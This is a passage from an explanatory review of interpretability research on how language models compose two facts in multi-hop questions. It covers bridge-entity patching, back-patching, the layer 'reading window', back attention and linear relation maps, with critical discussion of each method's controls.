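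| Llama 2, reworded question | 35.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenAlpaca, edited question | 58.0% | 95.3% |
| OpenAlpaca, reworded question | 42.7% | 70.5% |

These figures don't measure accuracy, since more than half of the originals passed before any editing even though the models had answered the questions wrongly. Memory injection raised Llama 2's score on the same measure only from 59.5% to 63.0%, and the Patchscopes repair lowered it to 53.0%.

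The copied attention output could already contain "United States", in which case the edit would supply the answer rather than the bridge entity. So Li and colleagues also tested questions with the same first hop but a different second hop. After they edited Llama 2 using the question about the creator's country, it correctly said that the creator had died in Baltimore, not Paris. The edit must have supplied information about Poe that was useful for answering more than the question about his nationality.

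But the benefit was much smaller for questions with a new second hop. In Llama 2, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 127% for these questions, compared with 1,700% for the edited questions. Much of the improvement on the edited questions may therefore have come from information about the answer itself.

### Moving a state between two tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick separated the bridge entity from the answer more directly by copying a hidden state between two tasks that share the first hop but differ in the second. Suppose they take a state from a run where the model has to give the German for the opposite of "hot" ("kalt") and insert it into a run where the model has to give the Spanish for the opposite of "big" ("pequeño"). If the state represents "cold" in a form that the Spanish task can use, the model should shift towards "frío".

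They took the state from wherever the intermediate word was most readable and inserted it at layer 18 of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95, the score of the answer that composition predicts ("frío" in the example) rose by 0.20, and the German answer's score rose by 0.24. The inserted state therefore contained information useful for the Spanish task, but also the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

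The test included only one pair of factual tasks, which go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive. The effects on these tasks were smaller than for antonyms. They were larger on questions where the logit lens detected the intermediate entity than on those where it didn't. This makes it more likely that the two groups of questions are processed differently, rather than the lens just missing the entity in the second group.

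The comparison may still be unfair to the second group, because Khandelwal and Pavlick chose where to insert the state using examples with a readable intermediate value. If the model uses the bridge entity at a different layer or in a different form for the other questions, inserting the state there would have little effect.

### Making the model stop at the bridge

In a different experiment, the AI company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a two-hop riddle about *The Lion King*. The correct answer was Scar, who killed Simba's father. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model changed its answer to the bridge entity, Simba.

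*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests this effect in its three small models, using only the 10 or 11 of its 20 chains that each model answered correctly and with enough confidence. For each chain, it sets 12 selected neurons to the activity they had when the model answered the first-hop question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The models then began their answers with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never made a model prefer the bridge entity.

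These models often give the bridge entity as their answer even without intervention, and Li and colleagues found the same kind of error in 36% of a sample of 200 two-hop examples. These results suggest that models often find the bridge entity but fail to use it to reach the answer.

These results don't establish that the model uses Simba to find Scar. The copied activity comes from the last token of a question whose answer is Simba, so it may just push the model to write that name. Copying activity from an unrelated two-hop question also made the correct answer much less competitive, so part of the effect is general disruption.

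The 12 neurons aren't a unique location for the bridge entity either. Between one and eight of them were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The groups worked on reworded versions of the same question but had little effect on other chains, so they don't look like a general mechanism for the second hop.

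### Using an entity and normally computing it

The repair experiments show why a successful insertion doesn't establish that a model composes the relations itself. Many of those models failed the original question but did better once researchers supplied the bridge entity or moved it. These models could use the entity without having computed it in a usable form themselves. Similarly, a model might answer a question directly, without using a bridge entity, and still respond to an inserted one because it has learned to use such entities in other questions.

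The Dallas case is stronger because the Texas features were active before the researchers changed anything. Together with the swap, this makes it likely that the model normally relies at least partly on those features to answer. To estimate how much, researchers would need to suppress them without pushing the model towards another state, and measure how much of Austin's probability remained.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, which prove only that a mechanism exists, not how often models use it. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, but that figure doesn't estimate how often Claude composes facts, since a graph can fail because the method misses the mechanism.

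Larger tests can measure rates, but only for the models and questions they cover. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that restoring the old bridge entity in models that had learned new facts through fine-tuning reduced successful composition from 51–53% to 12–31%.

Most of the clear swaps also involve states or countries, and models handled countries better than any other type of bridge entity in SOCRATES. Swaps with numbers would be more informative. In Greenblatt's question about Tesla's age at death, replacing 86 with 79 should change the answer from radon to gold, and a shortcut is much less likely to hide or imitate that effect.

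## Whether the second step starts too late in the network

Models often answer a two-hop question better when researchers insert the bridge entity or move it elsewhere in the network. This suggests that the model has the second fact but can't retrieve it in time. Biran and colleagues made this idea the best-known explanation of two-hop failures.

When a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", its early layers identify John Lennon and its middle layers carry that information to the last token. Only the later layers are left to find Yoko Ono, and they may not store the fact that she was Lennon's spouse.

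The hypothesis is that a bridge entity is useful only if it forms early enough in the network, and that models often fail because it forms too late. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### Right answers compared with wrong ones

If models make errors because they resolve the bridge entity too late, it should appear at later layers when they answer wrongly. Biran and colleagues compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the bridge entity was readable at the first entity's position.

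They also looked for the layer at which information moves from there to the last token. One of their methods was attention knockout, which blocks attention between the two positions in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the model then stopped answering correctly, those layers had carried information it needed for the answer. For questions the model had already answered wrongly, they counted any change in the generated text as the same evidence.

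They also counted a transfer if they could read the bridge entity at the last token, or if it was the top word in the output of an attention or feedforward sublayer there. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 71% to 95% of wrong answers, nearly as often as in right ones. These combined figures don't show how often knockout alone detected one.

The table gives the average layer at which each event first occurred.

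| Model | Bridge entity readable, right answers | Bridge entity readable, wrong answers | Transfer detected, right answers | Transfer detected, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

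Llama 3 8B fits the hypothesis best, with the bridge entity appearing three layers later when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The delay is about two layers in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, about one in Pythia 12B and almost zero in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the answer is wrong.

The timing of the transfer differs more consistently, starting earlier for wrong answers than for right ones in five of the six models. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer for wrong answers comes at layer 7.5 on average, before the average layer at which the bridge entity, such as Lennon, becomes readable. For right answers, it comes after the bridge entity. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal. Information may therefore sometimes move from the song's position to the last token too early, before the song's position encodes the performer.

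But the looser rule for wrong answers could produce this pattern by itself. Blocking a few early layers can change a wrong answer into a different wrong answer much more easily than it can make a right answer wrong. The two sets of questions may also contain different mixes of bridge entity types, because Biran and colleagues sampled up to 100 right answers but only up to 50 wrong ones for each type. A model may also know the facts behind its right answers better, which could make the bridge entity appear earlier even if its early appearance isn't why the model succeeds.

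### Back-patching

To test the hypothesis more directly, Biran and colleagues gave the late result another chance in the early layers. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one token position after a later layer, the source.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and replace the hidden state at the same position in an earlier layer, the target, with the saved one.
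3. Let the forward pass continue from there and generate an answer.
4. Repeat with other pairs of source and target layers, and count the question as rescued if any pair produces the correct answer.

The method needs no training. Unlike adding Lennon's name by hand, it also doesn't require knowing the bridge entity, because the copied state comes entirely from the model's own first attempt.

The table gives the share of wrongly answered questions that back-patching corrected at each position. The last column gives the share for which Patchscopes could decode the correct answer at the last token before patching.

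| Model | Rescued at the first entity | Rescued at the last token | Answer already readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 52% |

Which layer pairs work depends on the token position. At the last token in Llama 2 13B, back-patching succeeds most often when it copies a hidden state from an upper layer into a lower one. This fits the hypothesis well, since the lower layers could then supply a fact that the upper layers lack.

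At the first entity, copying works best from low layers, around where the network resolves the first hop, and copying into a high layer never works. Biran and colleagues suggest that this copying gives the model another chance to finish the first hop. Correcting an answer this way may therefore have little to do with where the network stores the second fact.

Back-patching also gives the network more steps. If a state from layer 20 of a 32-layer model re-enters at layer 5, it goes through 47 layers in total, 20 before the patch and 27 after. The model might have needed the extra computation rather than the particular facts stored in its lower layers.

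### How much the search contributes

A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a question counts as rescued if any one of them succeeds. If each pair had an independent one in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, the search would rescue 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs often produce the same text, so luck would contribute less than this. But a model that gives similar probabilities to a few countries could easily produce the right one after a small disturbance.

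The rescue rates are therefore upper bounds on what back-patching could achieve if the layers had to be chosen in advance. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some patches work and nobody knows beforehand which ones. They expect chain of thought to be far more effective.

They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers correct. This shows only that, for each of those questions, at least one pair of layers left the answer correct. Using the same pair for every question could still make many correct answers wrong.

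The evidence so far lacks a control that disturbs the network in the same way without giving it the result it computed late. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) reports such a control on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The questions shift a weekday twice, and the model answers 36% of them correctly, compared with 96% for a single shift. The control copied in a state from another question with a different answer.

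Serval screened 78 layer pairs and retested the best two. Copying layer 16 into layer 13 beat the control by 7.7 percentage points in the first run, 2.8 in the second and 8.6 on new questions in the third. Copying layer 19 into layer 10 beat it by 1.4 and 8.8 points in the first two runs and fell 1.0 point short in the third. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a network computes the second hop. He tested weekday arithmetic, not factual recall, so we can't use his small gains to estimate how much of the 32% to 66% is luck, but they show why a search over layer pairs needs a control.

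### When a model recognises a picture too late

Models that take pictures as well as text provide a separate test of whether the second hop starts too late. Recognising the pictured object is the first hop, and recalling a fact about it is the second. *Too Late to Recall* compares the accuracy of 14 such models on this task with accuracy on a text-only version, using only pictures whose subject the model could name. Eleven of the 14 recalled fewer facts from the picture than from the name. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered 28% of questions about pictures, while the text model it is built on correctly answered 44% of the same questions in text.

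Simple classifiers could identify the pictured object only from the middle or later layers of three LLaVA models, all of which lost many facts. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost few or none, the classifiers worked at every layer. These two models were also trained much more on pictures, which might help recall in other ways.

The researchers therefore tried to repair the LLaVA models on questions that the text model answered correctly and the picture model got wrong. They copied the text model's early feedforward outputs for the entity's name into the picture model. This recovered 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions. The difference supports the idea that the picture model skips a lookup in its early layers.

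Back-patching recovered only 13%. It used one fixed block of source layers and one fixed block of target layers for each model, so it couldn't benefit from a search over layers. The low rate may also mean that late states encode the right entity in a form that early layers can't use. If so, a failed back-patch is weak evidence against the claim that the second step starts too late.

### The reading window

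An experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* avoids the problem of form by inserting each hidden state at the same layer it was taken from. Suppose a two-hop question asks for the head of government of a certain person's country of citizenship, which is Japan. The experiment runs the model on "This is about Japan" and saves the hidden state at "Japan" after, say, layer 8. It then runs the model on the two-hop question and inserts the saved state after layer 8, at the last token of the phrase that describes the country.

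Each inserted state represents the true bridge entity in a form natural to its layer, so only the layer changes between tests. If the second hop could start at any layer, late insertions should work too. The table shows the results on chains of facts from the MQuAKE dataset.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without insertion | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Best accuracy with insertion | 20% | 26% | 20% |
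| Accuracy when the question names the entity | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Layers where insertion works best | 2–10 | 0–10 | 6–12 |

Insertion at an early-to-middle layer gave about 60% to 90% of the accuracy of naming the entity. The benefit declined after those layers, and late insertion failed. Even naming the entity gave at most 34% accuracy, probably in part because the researcher didn't limit the test to chains whose second fact the models knew.

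The contrast was sharper for an invented relation between people and holiday destinations, which Qwen3-4B had learned through fine-tuning. Inserting the destination at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy on the second hop from 10% to 80%. When it was inserted at layer 24 or later, accuracy never exceeded 17%.

A different test shows how late in the network the model still uses the bridge entity. On questions the model answers correctly, the test stops all later tokens from reading the position where the description of the bridge entity ends, from a chosen layer upwards. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, a cut from layer 22 kept 86% of the correct answers, and a cut from layer 24 kept 99%. The corresponding point, where the model no longer needs that position, is layer 18 in Llama 3 and layer 26 in Qwen3.

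Together, the two tests define what the paper calls a reading window. In Qwen2.5, the bridge entity has to be in place by about layer 10, and later tokens keep reading it until about layer 24. An insertion at layer 15 does little even though it falls within this period, probably because later tokens collect information over many layers and by then have already read an incomplete or wrong entity and missed some of the lookups they need.

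Some correct answers don't seem to depend on this window, since even a cut from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of all correct answers. The model may have reached the rest through a shortcut or by using information that had already moved to another token.

The insertion experiments are the best evidence that timing matters, because they vary the layer directly and don't count a success whenever the best of hundreds of attempts works. The models also did better when a bridge entity was inserted at a suitable layer. On 213 other questions, inserting a different bridge entity this way produced the correct answer for that entity 57% to 68% of the time, while the same models answered only 43% to 51% of the original questions correctly.

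It is less certain that natural errors have this cause. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at an average layer of 8.9 in right answers and 11.9 in wrong ones. Insertion works best up to layer 10, which lies between the two. This is suggestive, but the averages come from different questions. Biran and colleagues could also read the bridge entity in only 46% of that model's wrong answers, and in the rest it may never have formed.

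A test of facts that Qwen2.5 already knew supports the same conclusion. At the end of "[book] was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten words for 78% of 1,302 works. At the end of the description in "The person who wrote [book] died in", it did so for at most 0.1% of works at any layer from 8 to 26. The logit lens could be missing an author stored in another form, but inserting the author at layer 8 raised accuracy from 27% to 39%, so the model had often lacked a usable representation of the author. A late second hop may therefore explain only some failures, while in others the network never produces an entity that the second hop can use.

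### Weak recall as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues explain back-patching by proposing that the model first recalls information broadly and then selects an answer, so the second hop doesn't have to come after the first. On this view, a model that has stored both facts can fail because its lower layers recall too little about the later hops, or because its upper layers don't select the answer strongly enough. Back-patching helps because it inserts a richer state into a low layer, which makes recall of the answer more likely. Knockout makes recall less likely because it keeps information that would have prompted it from reaching the last token.

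Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare wrong answers with right ones. They could read later entities less often when the answer was wrong, especially in the early layers at the last token. In the upper layers, the answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities. These observations fit weak recall, but starting the second hop too late would probably produce much the same pattern. They didn't run any back-patching.

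The results of Biran and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In each of their six models, the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrects at the last token is within ten percentage points of the share for which the correct answer was already readable there. If these are largely the same questions, back-patching may often strengthen an answer that the model has already partly recalled. But they may not be the same questions, and both measures count the best of many attempts, so both would be higher wherever the right answer is easy to hit by luck.

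The two explanations differ in what the copied state needs to contain. If the second step starts too late, a state that represents only John Lennon should be enough, because the lower layers can retrieve who his wife is. If recall is weak, a state that already contains some trace of Yoko Ono should work much better.

One could test this by taking the state from a late layer on a question with the same first hop but a different second hop, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is", and inserting it into an early layer on the question about the spouse. That state should contain Lennon, and perhaps Liverpool, but a question about birthplace should not make Ono prominent. If the second step normally starts too late, the model should now answer "Yoko Ono". If the problem is weak recall, the insertion should help less or shift the answer towards Liverpool. A further check would be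 to replace Lennon with another performer before copying the state, since only a model that performs the second lookup should name the new performer's spouse.

The insertion experiment already comes close to this test. "This is about Japan" doesn't mention the head of government, so nothing in the sentence should make the saved state favour that answer in particular. Yet inserting the state early raised accuracy, which shows that the bridge entity can be enough. This result doesn't rule out broad recall, because a state for Japan may contain many facts about the country, including its leader's name.

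The account of Liu and colleagues will be hard to reject outright because it allows for both routes. Tests like these could at least estimate how much each route contributes.

### A trained way back to the early layers

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, partly agree that the second step starts too late, but think that competition between answers also matters. They studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. This wording is harder than "the spouse of the mother of Mozart" because "Mozart" comes before both relations, so the model can identify the mother only at a later token.

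They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 such questions about people and compared three candidate answers. The model ranked the correct person highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation (Mozart's own wife, Constanze) in 5.3%.

To see why the model so often answers "Maria", the study measured how much individual neurons at each layer and position raise the probability of the model's answer. In this model, layers 7 to 20 mostly add general facts about an entity, and layers 20 to 31 combine those facts with the relation to select an object. When the model wrongly answered "Maria", the upper layers at the word "mother" influenced the answer much more than when the model was right.

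Those upper layers already favour "Maria", because up to that word the prompt is identical to "Mozart's mother is". If the last token reads them at layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to get from Maria to Leopold. These last layers do make Leopold more likely, so they hold some of the second fact, but the same information makes Maria even more likely. This would also explain why models so often answer two-hop questions with the bridge entity.

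Their remedy, back attention, works like back-patching except that training determines which states to copy. The model first processes the whole prompt as usual. A chosen low layer can then read the hidden states that higher layers produced at any token position. If h_low is the low layer's input and h_high the saved higher states, the added attention output is

B = softmax[(h_low W_q)(h_high W_k)ᵀ / √d] (h_high W_v) W_o.

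The W matrices are new and learned in training, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights, so the low layer takes most from the states that best match its query. The model adds B to the layer's input and runs again from there.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou inserted back attention at layer 6 of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-hop questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues rose from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8%. In the Mozart question, the last token at layer 6 drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", which is the transfer the method was meant to enable.

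The comparison is with the same models before any training on the task, so the route back may not account for the whole gain. Training on two-hop questions could also teach a model the format or the common answers, or teach it not to stop at the bridge entity. A fairer comparison would be with the same models trained with an addition of the same size at layer 6 that gets no input from the higher layers.

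A small experiment on sums of two-digit numbers comes closer to isolating the mechanism, because all the networks learned from the same data. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. The model with back attention runs its only layer twice, much as a looped network does, so it may have gained as much from the second run as from the choice of what to read.

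## Two relation maps in sequence or one combined map

Back-patching and back attention both feed a result from a later layer into an earlier one. The algebra of relation maps explains why a network that composes two relations would need such a step, and why we can't tell from its answers alone whether it used one.

### Estimating a relation map

A linear relational map predicts an object's vector from a subject's vector:

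o = Ws + b.

W is a matrix and b is a vector, and both stay the same for every subject of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues take them from the model itself instead of training them. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is a middle-layer hidden state at "Davis", and o is the last-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Let F be everything the model computes between the two. F isn't linear, but a linear function can approximate it near a known subject s₀, much as a tangent approximates a curve near one point:

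F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian, the same kind of matrix as in the Jacobian lens. Multiplying out gives W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. Hernandez and colleagues average W and b over eight subjects of the same relation. The averaged W understates how strongly the output responds to the subject, so they multiply it by a constant greater than 1.

They then applied the map to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, the share of cases in which its top-ranked word matched the model's own. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. They also used the map in reverse to calculate how to change Miles Davis's vector so that the model would answer "guitar". Such edits often worked, which is evidence that these maps describe something the model uses.

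Some relations have no good linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between relations in OLMo-3-7B, with faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father.

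A low score could also result from how researchers estimate the map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian approximation crude, and their trained probe detects linear structure that the approximation misses. They also find that the fit varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

A high score can also be misleading, because it usually covers only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo which university a person attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map could match that token without identifying the university, and a second hop to the university's founder would then lack the information it needs.

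### Chaining two maps

Suppose the "author" map has W₁ and b₁, and the "city of birth" map has W₂ and b₂. The first map's output belongs to the last layer and the second map's input to a middle layer, so some further step T has to turn one into the other. This makes the chain

W₂(T(W₁s + b₁)) + b₂.

Back-patching uses the simplest possible T, which copies the vector without changing it. Back attention learns a T through training.

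If T is also a matrix, multiplying out gives

(W₂TW₁)s + (W₂Tb₁ + b₂).

This is again one matrix times s plus one vector. Any function of this form is affine, and a chain of affine maps is always a single affine map.

An example with invented vectors of two numbers shows what follows from this. Let the three steps be:

- **Author map:** (x, y) becomes (x + y + 1, y).
- **T:** (x, y) becomes (y, x).
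- **City map:** (x, y) becomes (2x + 1, y).

| | *Ulysses* | *The Trial* |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Author, as an output | (4, 2) | (5, 1) |
| Author, as a subject | (2, 4) | (1, 5) |
| City | (5, 4), Dublin | (3, 5), Prague |

Without T, the city map would turn Joyce's output vector into (9, 2), which is neither city.

Suppose a second network contains only the map from (x, y) to (2y + 1, x + y + 1). It sends *Ulysses* to (5, 4) and *The Trial* to (3, 5), and it agrees with the first network on every other input, so we can't tell the two apart from their answers. But if we replace Joyce's vector (2, 4) with Kafka's (1, 5) in the first network, its answer for *Ulysses* changes to Prague. We can't make this replacement in the second network because it has no author vector.

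Researchers couldn't work out the network's steps from the exact combined map either, because it can be split into two steps in infinitely many ways. For example, we could double every number in the author's vector and halve every number in the matrix that acts on it, and the resulting cities would be the same. Researchers have to look at the intermediate state to find out which split the network uses, if any.

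A network's answers can sometimes be evidence against composition. *Ulysses* and *Dubliners* have the same author, so a network that uses the same Joyce vector to find the author's birthplace for both books must give the same city. If a network gives two different cities, it can't have reached both through that vector. Giving the same city doesn't prove composition, since a combined map could also give Dublin for both books.

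### What the step between the maps has to do

In a real model, T probably has to do much more than rearrange numbers. A relation map works well on a subject's vector only after the model's early layers have added facts about that subject. When Hernandez and colleagues applied maps to the subject's initial vector, before those layers, faithfulness was much lower. The city map therefore needs a vector for Joyce that already contains his birthplace. If the author map's output identifies only his name, as it may, T would have to add the birthplace.

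T would then have to supply the birthplace, which is most of the second hop. In transformers, the feedforward layers largely do this, and they aren't linear. If T isn't linear, the whole chain may not be affine, and there may be no single matrix that reproduces it. The general problem remains, because a large enough memorised list could still match every answer.

The vector also has to arrive in the right layers. In GPT-J, the map from a person to their sport works well on hidden states from layers 7 to 17, but its faithfulness drops sharply in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. This fits the insertion experiments, in which a bridge entity was useful only in early to middle layers.

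### Why adding a vector isn't enough

The simplest relation map is a translation, which adds the same vector to every subject. Suppose "spouse" adds (2, 0) and "mother" adds (0, 3). If a person's vector is (1, 1), their spouse's mother and their mother's spouse are both at (3, 4), because addition gives the same result in either order. A model that used only translations, including for T, therefore couldn't distinguish someone's mother-in-law from their father.

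Matrices don't have this limitation. Suppose "spouse" swaps the two numbers and "mother" doubles the second. Starting from (1, 3), the mother of the spouse is at (3, 2), while the spouse of the mother is at (6, 1). Applying the swap twice returns the original person, as "spouse of the spouse" should. A translation can do that only if it adds zero, which would make everyone their own spouse.

Translations also fail when several subjects share an object. If "author" adds the same vector to *Ulysses* and *Dubliners*, both results can equal Joyce's vector only if the two books have identical vectors. As this limitation would suggest, translations matched GPT-J's answers less often than full linear maps did. Even so, how closely a translation fits a two-hop task is related to whether the bridge entity appears.

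### Tasks with and without a visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate results in a wide range of tasks:

| Kind of task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Antonym | Translation into Spanish, German or French |
| Creative works | Author of a book, artist of a song or director of a film | Birth year |
| Places | Country of a park or landmark | Capital |
| People | University attended | Founding year or founder |
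| Products | Company | Chief executive or headquarters |
| Numbers | Add 10, add 100, take the remainder after division by 20, or turn number words into digits | Double it |
| Spelling | Remove the last letter | Reverse the word |
| Colours | Shift the hue by 120 degrees | Name the colour |

Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations unnamed in their prompts because wording such as "the birth year of the director of" might have led the model to take two steps.

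They applied the logit lens at every layer and token position of the final query and scored each possible word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the lens ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. An example's bridge score is the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate result reaches at any layer or position. Some tasks work in either order, such as translating a word and then taking its antonym. For these, an intermediate result from either order counts.

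The main analysis covers the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and uses only examples where it got both single steps and the combined task right. Excluding the six tasks with fewer than ten such examples left 12 tasks.

Averaged over all these examples, the input becomes readable first, then the intermediate result, then the answer. But tasks differ widely. When the model goes from "bogus" to the Spanish "auténtico", an intermediate result like the antonym "authentic" typically appears clearly. When it goes from the film *Cape Fear* to 1942, the birth year of its director, Martin Scorsese, there is typically no readable trace of him. Of two tasks with the same structure, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", the lens detected an intermediate number in only one.

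Individual examples also tended to fall at one extreme or the other, with 82% having a bridge score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other Llama and OLMo models, 77% to 85% of examples fell in these ranges. Nearly all the antonym-to-Spanish examples were at the high end, and nearly all the film examples were at the low end.

The 82% figure may overstate how cleanly the examples split into two groups. A score of at least 0.5 means that the intermediate result ranked first or second somewhere, and a score below 0.1 means that it never reached the top ten. Only ranks three to ten lie between, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so most examples would probably fall outside that range even if the strength of the intermediate result varied smoothly.

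The film task may also be easier than it looks. Llama 3 splits 1942 into the tokens "194" and "2", so the first forward pass has to produce only the decade, and the period in which a film was made already narrows down when its director was born. The model needs the exact year to be marked correct, but it produces the last digit in a later pass, which this analysis doesn't cover. The model might use Scorsese as an intermediate step in that pass.

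### What the geometry predicts

To explain why some tasks show a bridge and others don't, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well adding a single vector to the input's representation predicts the final answer. They represented each input as the average of its tokens' vectors before the first layer. From 100 examples per task, they estimated the vector to add to this average to best match the answer's vector in the output vocabulary. They measured how closely the predicted and actual answer vectors pointed in the same direction on the remaining examples.

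The better a translation fitted a task, the less visible the bridge was. Across the 12 tasks, a straight line relating the two measures accounted for 65% of the variation in the bridge score (r² = 0.65). In the four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model learns some combined relations well enough in training to use them directly, and composes two relations only when it hasn't learned the combined one. On this view, the model could represent "birth year of a film's director" as a single relation, just like "director", but would have to compose "Spanish antonym" from two.

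This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the geometry to see whether the mechanism changed. The 12 tasks also aren't independent, since three start with the same antonym step. They differ in many other ways too, such as whether they involve words, numbers or names.

The measurement method could also explain part of the relationship. Both the translation fit and the logit lens depend on the model's output vocabulary. When Khandelwal and Pavlick read the hidden states with a form of Patchscopes instead, r² fell to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding these intermediate results.

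The translation score may also be too high for tasks whose answers are similar. The vectors for "193", "194" and "195" probably point in similar directions, so a translation that produces a vector near all of them would score well even if it didn't distinguish the right decade from the others. Shuffling the answers within each task and measuring how far the score drops would be a useful control.

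The fit of the second step alone predicted the bridge score nearly as well as the fit of the whole task did (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first step alone barely predicted it (r² = 0.02). The type of answer might therefore matter more than whether the model has a ready-made combined relation. A stronger test would be to train a model further on one combined relation until a translation fits it well, then check whether the bridge disappears.

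### Why accuracy hardly depends on the route

Composition was only weakly linked to accuracy in the main model, where differences in the bridge score accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The link was weaker in three of the other models, at 8% to 14%, and stronger in OLMo 2 13B, at 45%.

Either route can lead to a right or wrong answer. The direct route works when the model has learned a strong link between the input and the answer. The two-step route can produce the right bridge and then fail at the second step, and the lens showed clear intermediate results in many wrong answers. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all the tasks, the bridge looked weaker in wrong answers, but they think this was mostly because the right and wrong answers came from different mixes of tasks.

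The choice of questions could also hide an advantage of composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick deliberately picked well-known books, films and people, for which a model has had many chances to learn direct links. Their comparison doesn't separately test new combinations, where composition should help most.

### Maps that extract broad properties

Calling W₁ the "author" map assumes that it captures that particular relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, for up to 79 relations in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B. They trained their maps on correct answers instead of deriving them from the Jacobian.

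Many maps worked well on relations they weren't made for. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. The map for a landmark's country had much in common with the one for the language spoken in a country. Some overlaps were less meaningful. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" starts with the same token as "tall".

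Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly extract broad properties, such as "country of X", whatever kind of thing X is. This also helps explain why they could compress 47 maps, totaling about 788 million numbers, into a shared structure with fewer than a million and still get better accuracy than the Jacobian method. The gender result supports their conclusion least, because a map that mostly gives one of two answers can do fairly well on all three relations.

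If a model uses one general map for relations that lead to a country, it could often answer a two-hop question correctly without the first hop. Suppose the question asks for the birth country of whoever wrote *Ulysses*. Applying the country map directly to *Ulysses* may give Ireland, because the book's vector encodes many associations with Ireland. The model would reach the same answer as if it had found Joyce first, but it would have applied only one map.

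*The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, one of the books in Khandelwal and Pavlick's set, would distinguish a model that applies a country map directly to the book from one that first identifies the author. The author, John Boyne, is Irish, but the story is set in Germany and occupied Poland, so the country map should favour Germany or Poland, while a model that first identifies Boyne should answer Ireland.

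Broad properties also weaken the test of replacing Joyce with Kafka. If the answer changes from Dublin to Prague, the inserted vector may have contributed only "Czech", with Prague as the obvious city. Replacing Joyce with Colm Tóibín, another Irish novelist, would be a stricter test. The answer should change to Enniscorthy, where Tóibín was born, and a vector that conveyed only "Irish novelist" couldn't produce that. To count as composition rather than a shortcut, the second relation should depend on the particular entity that the first picks out.

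### Two steps without a named bridge

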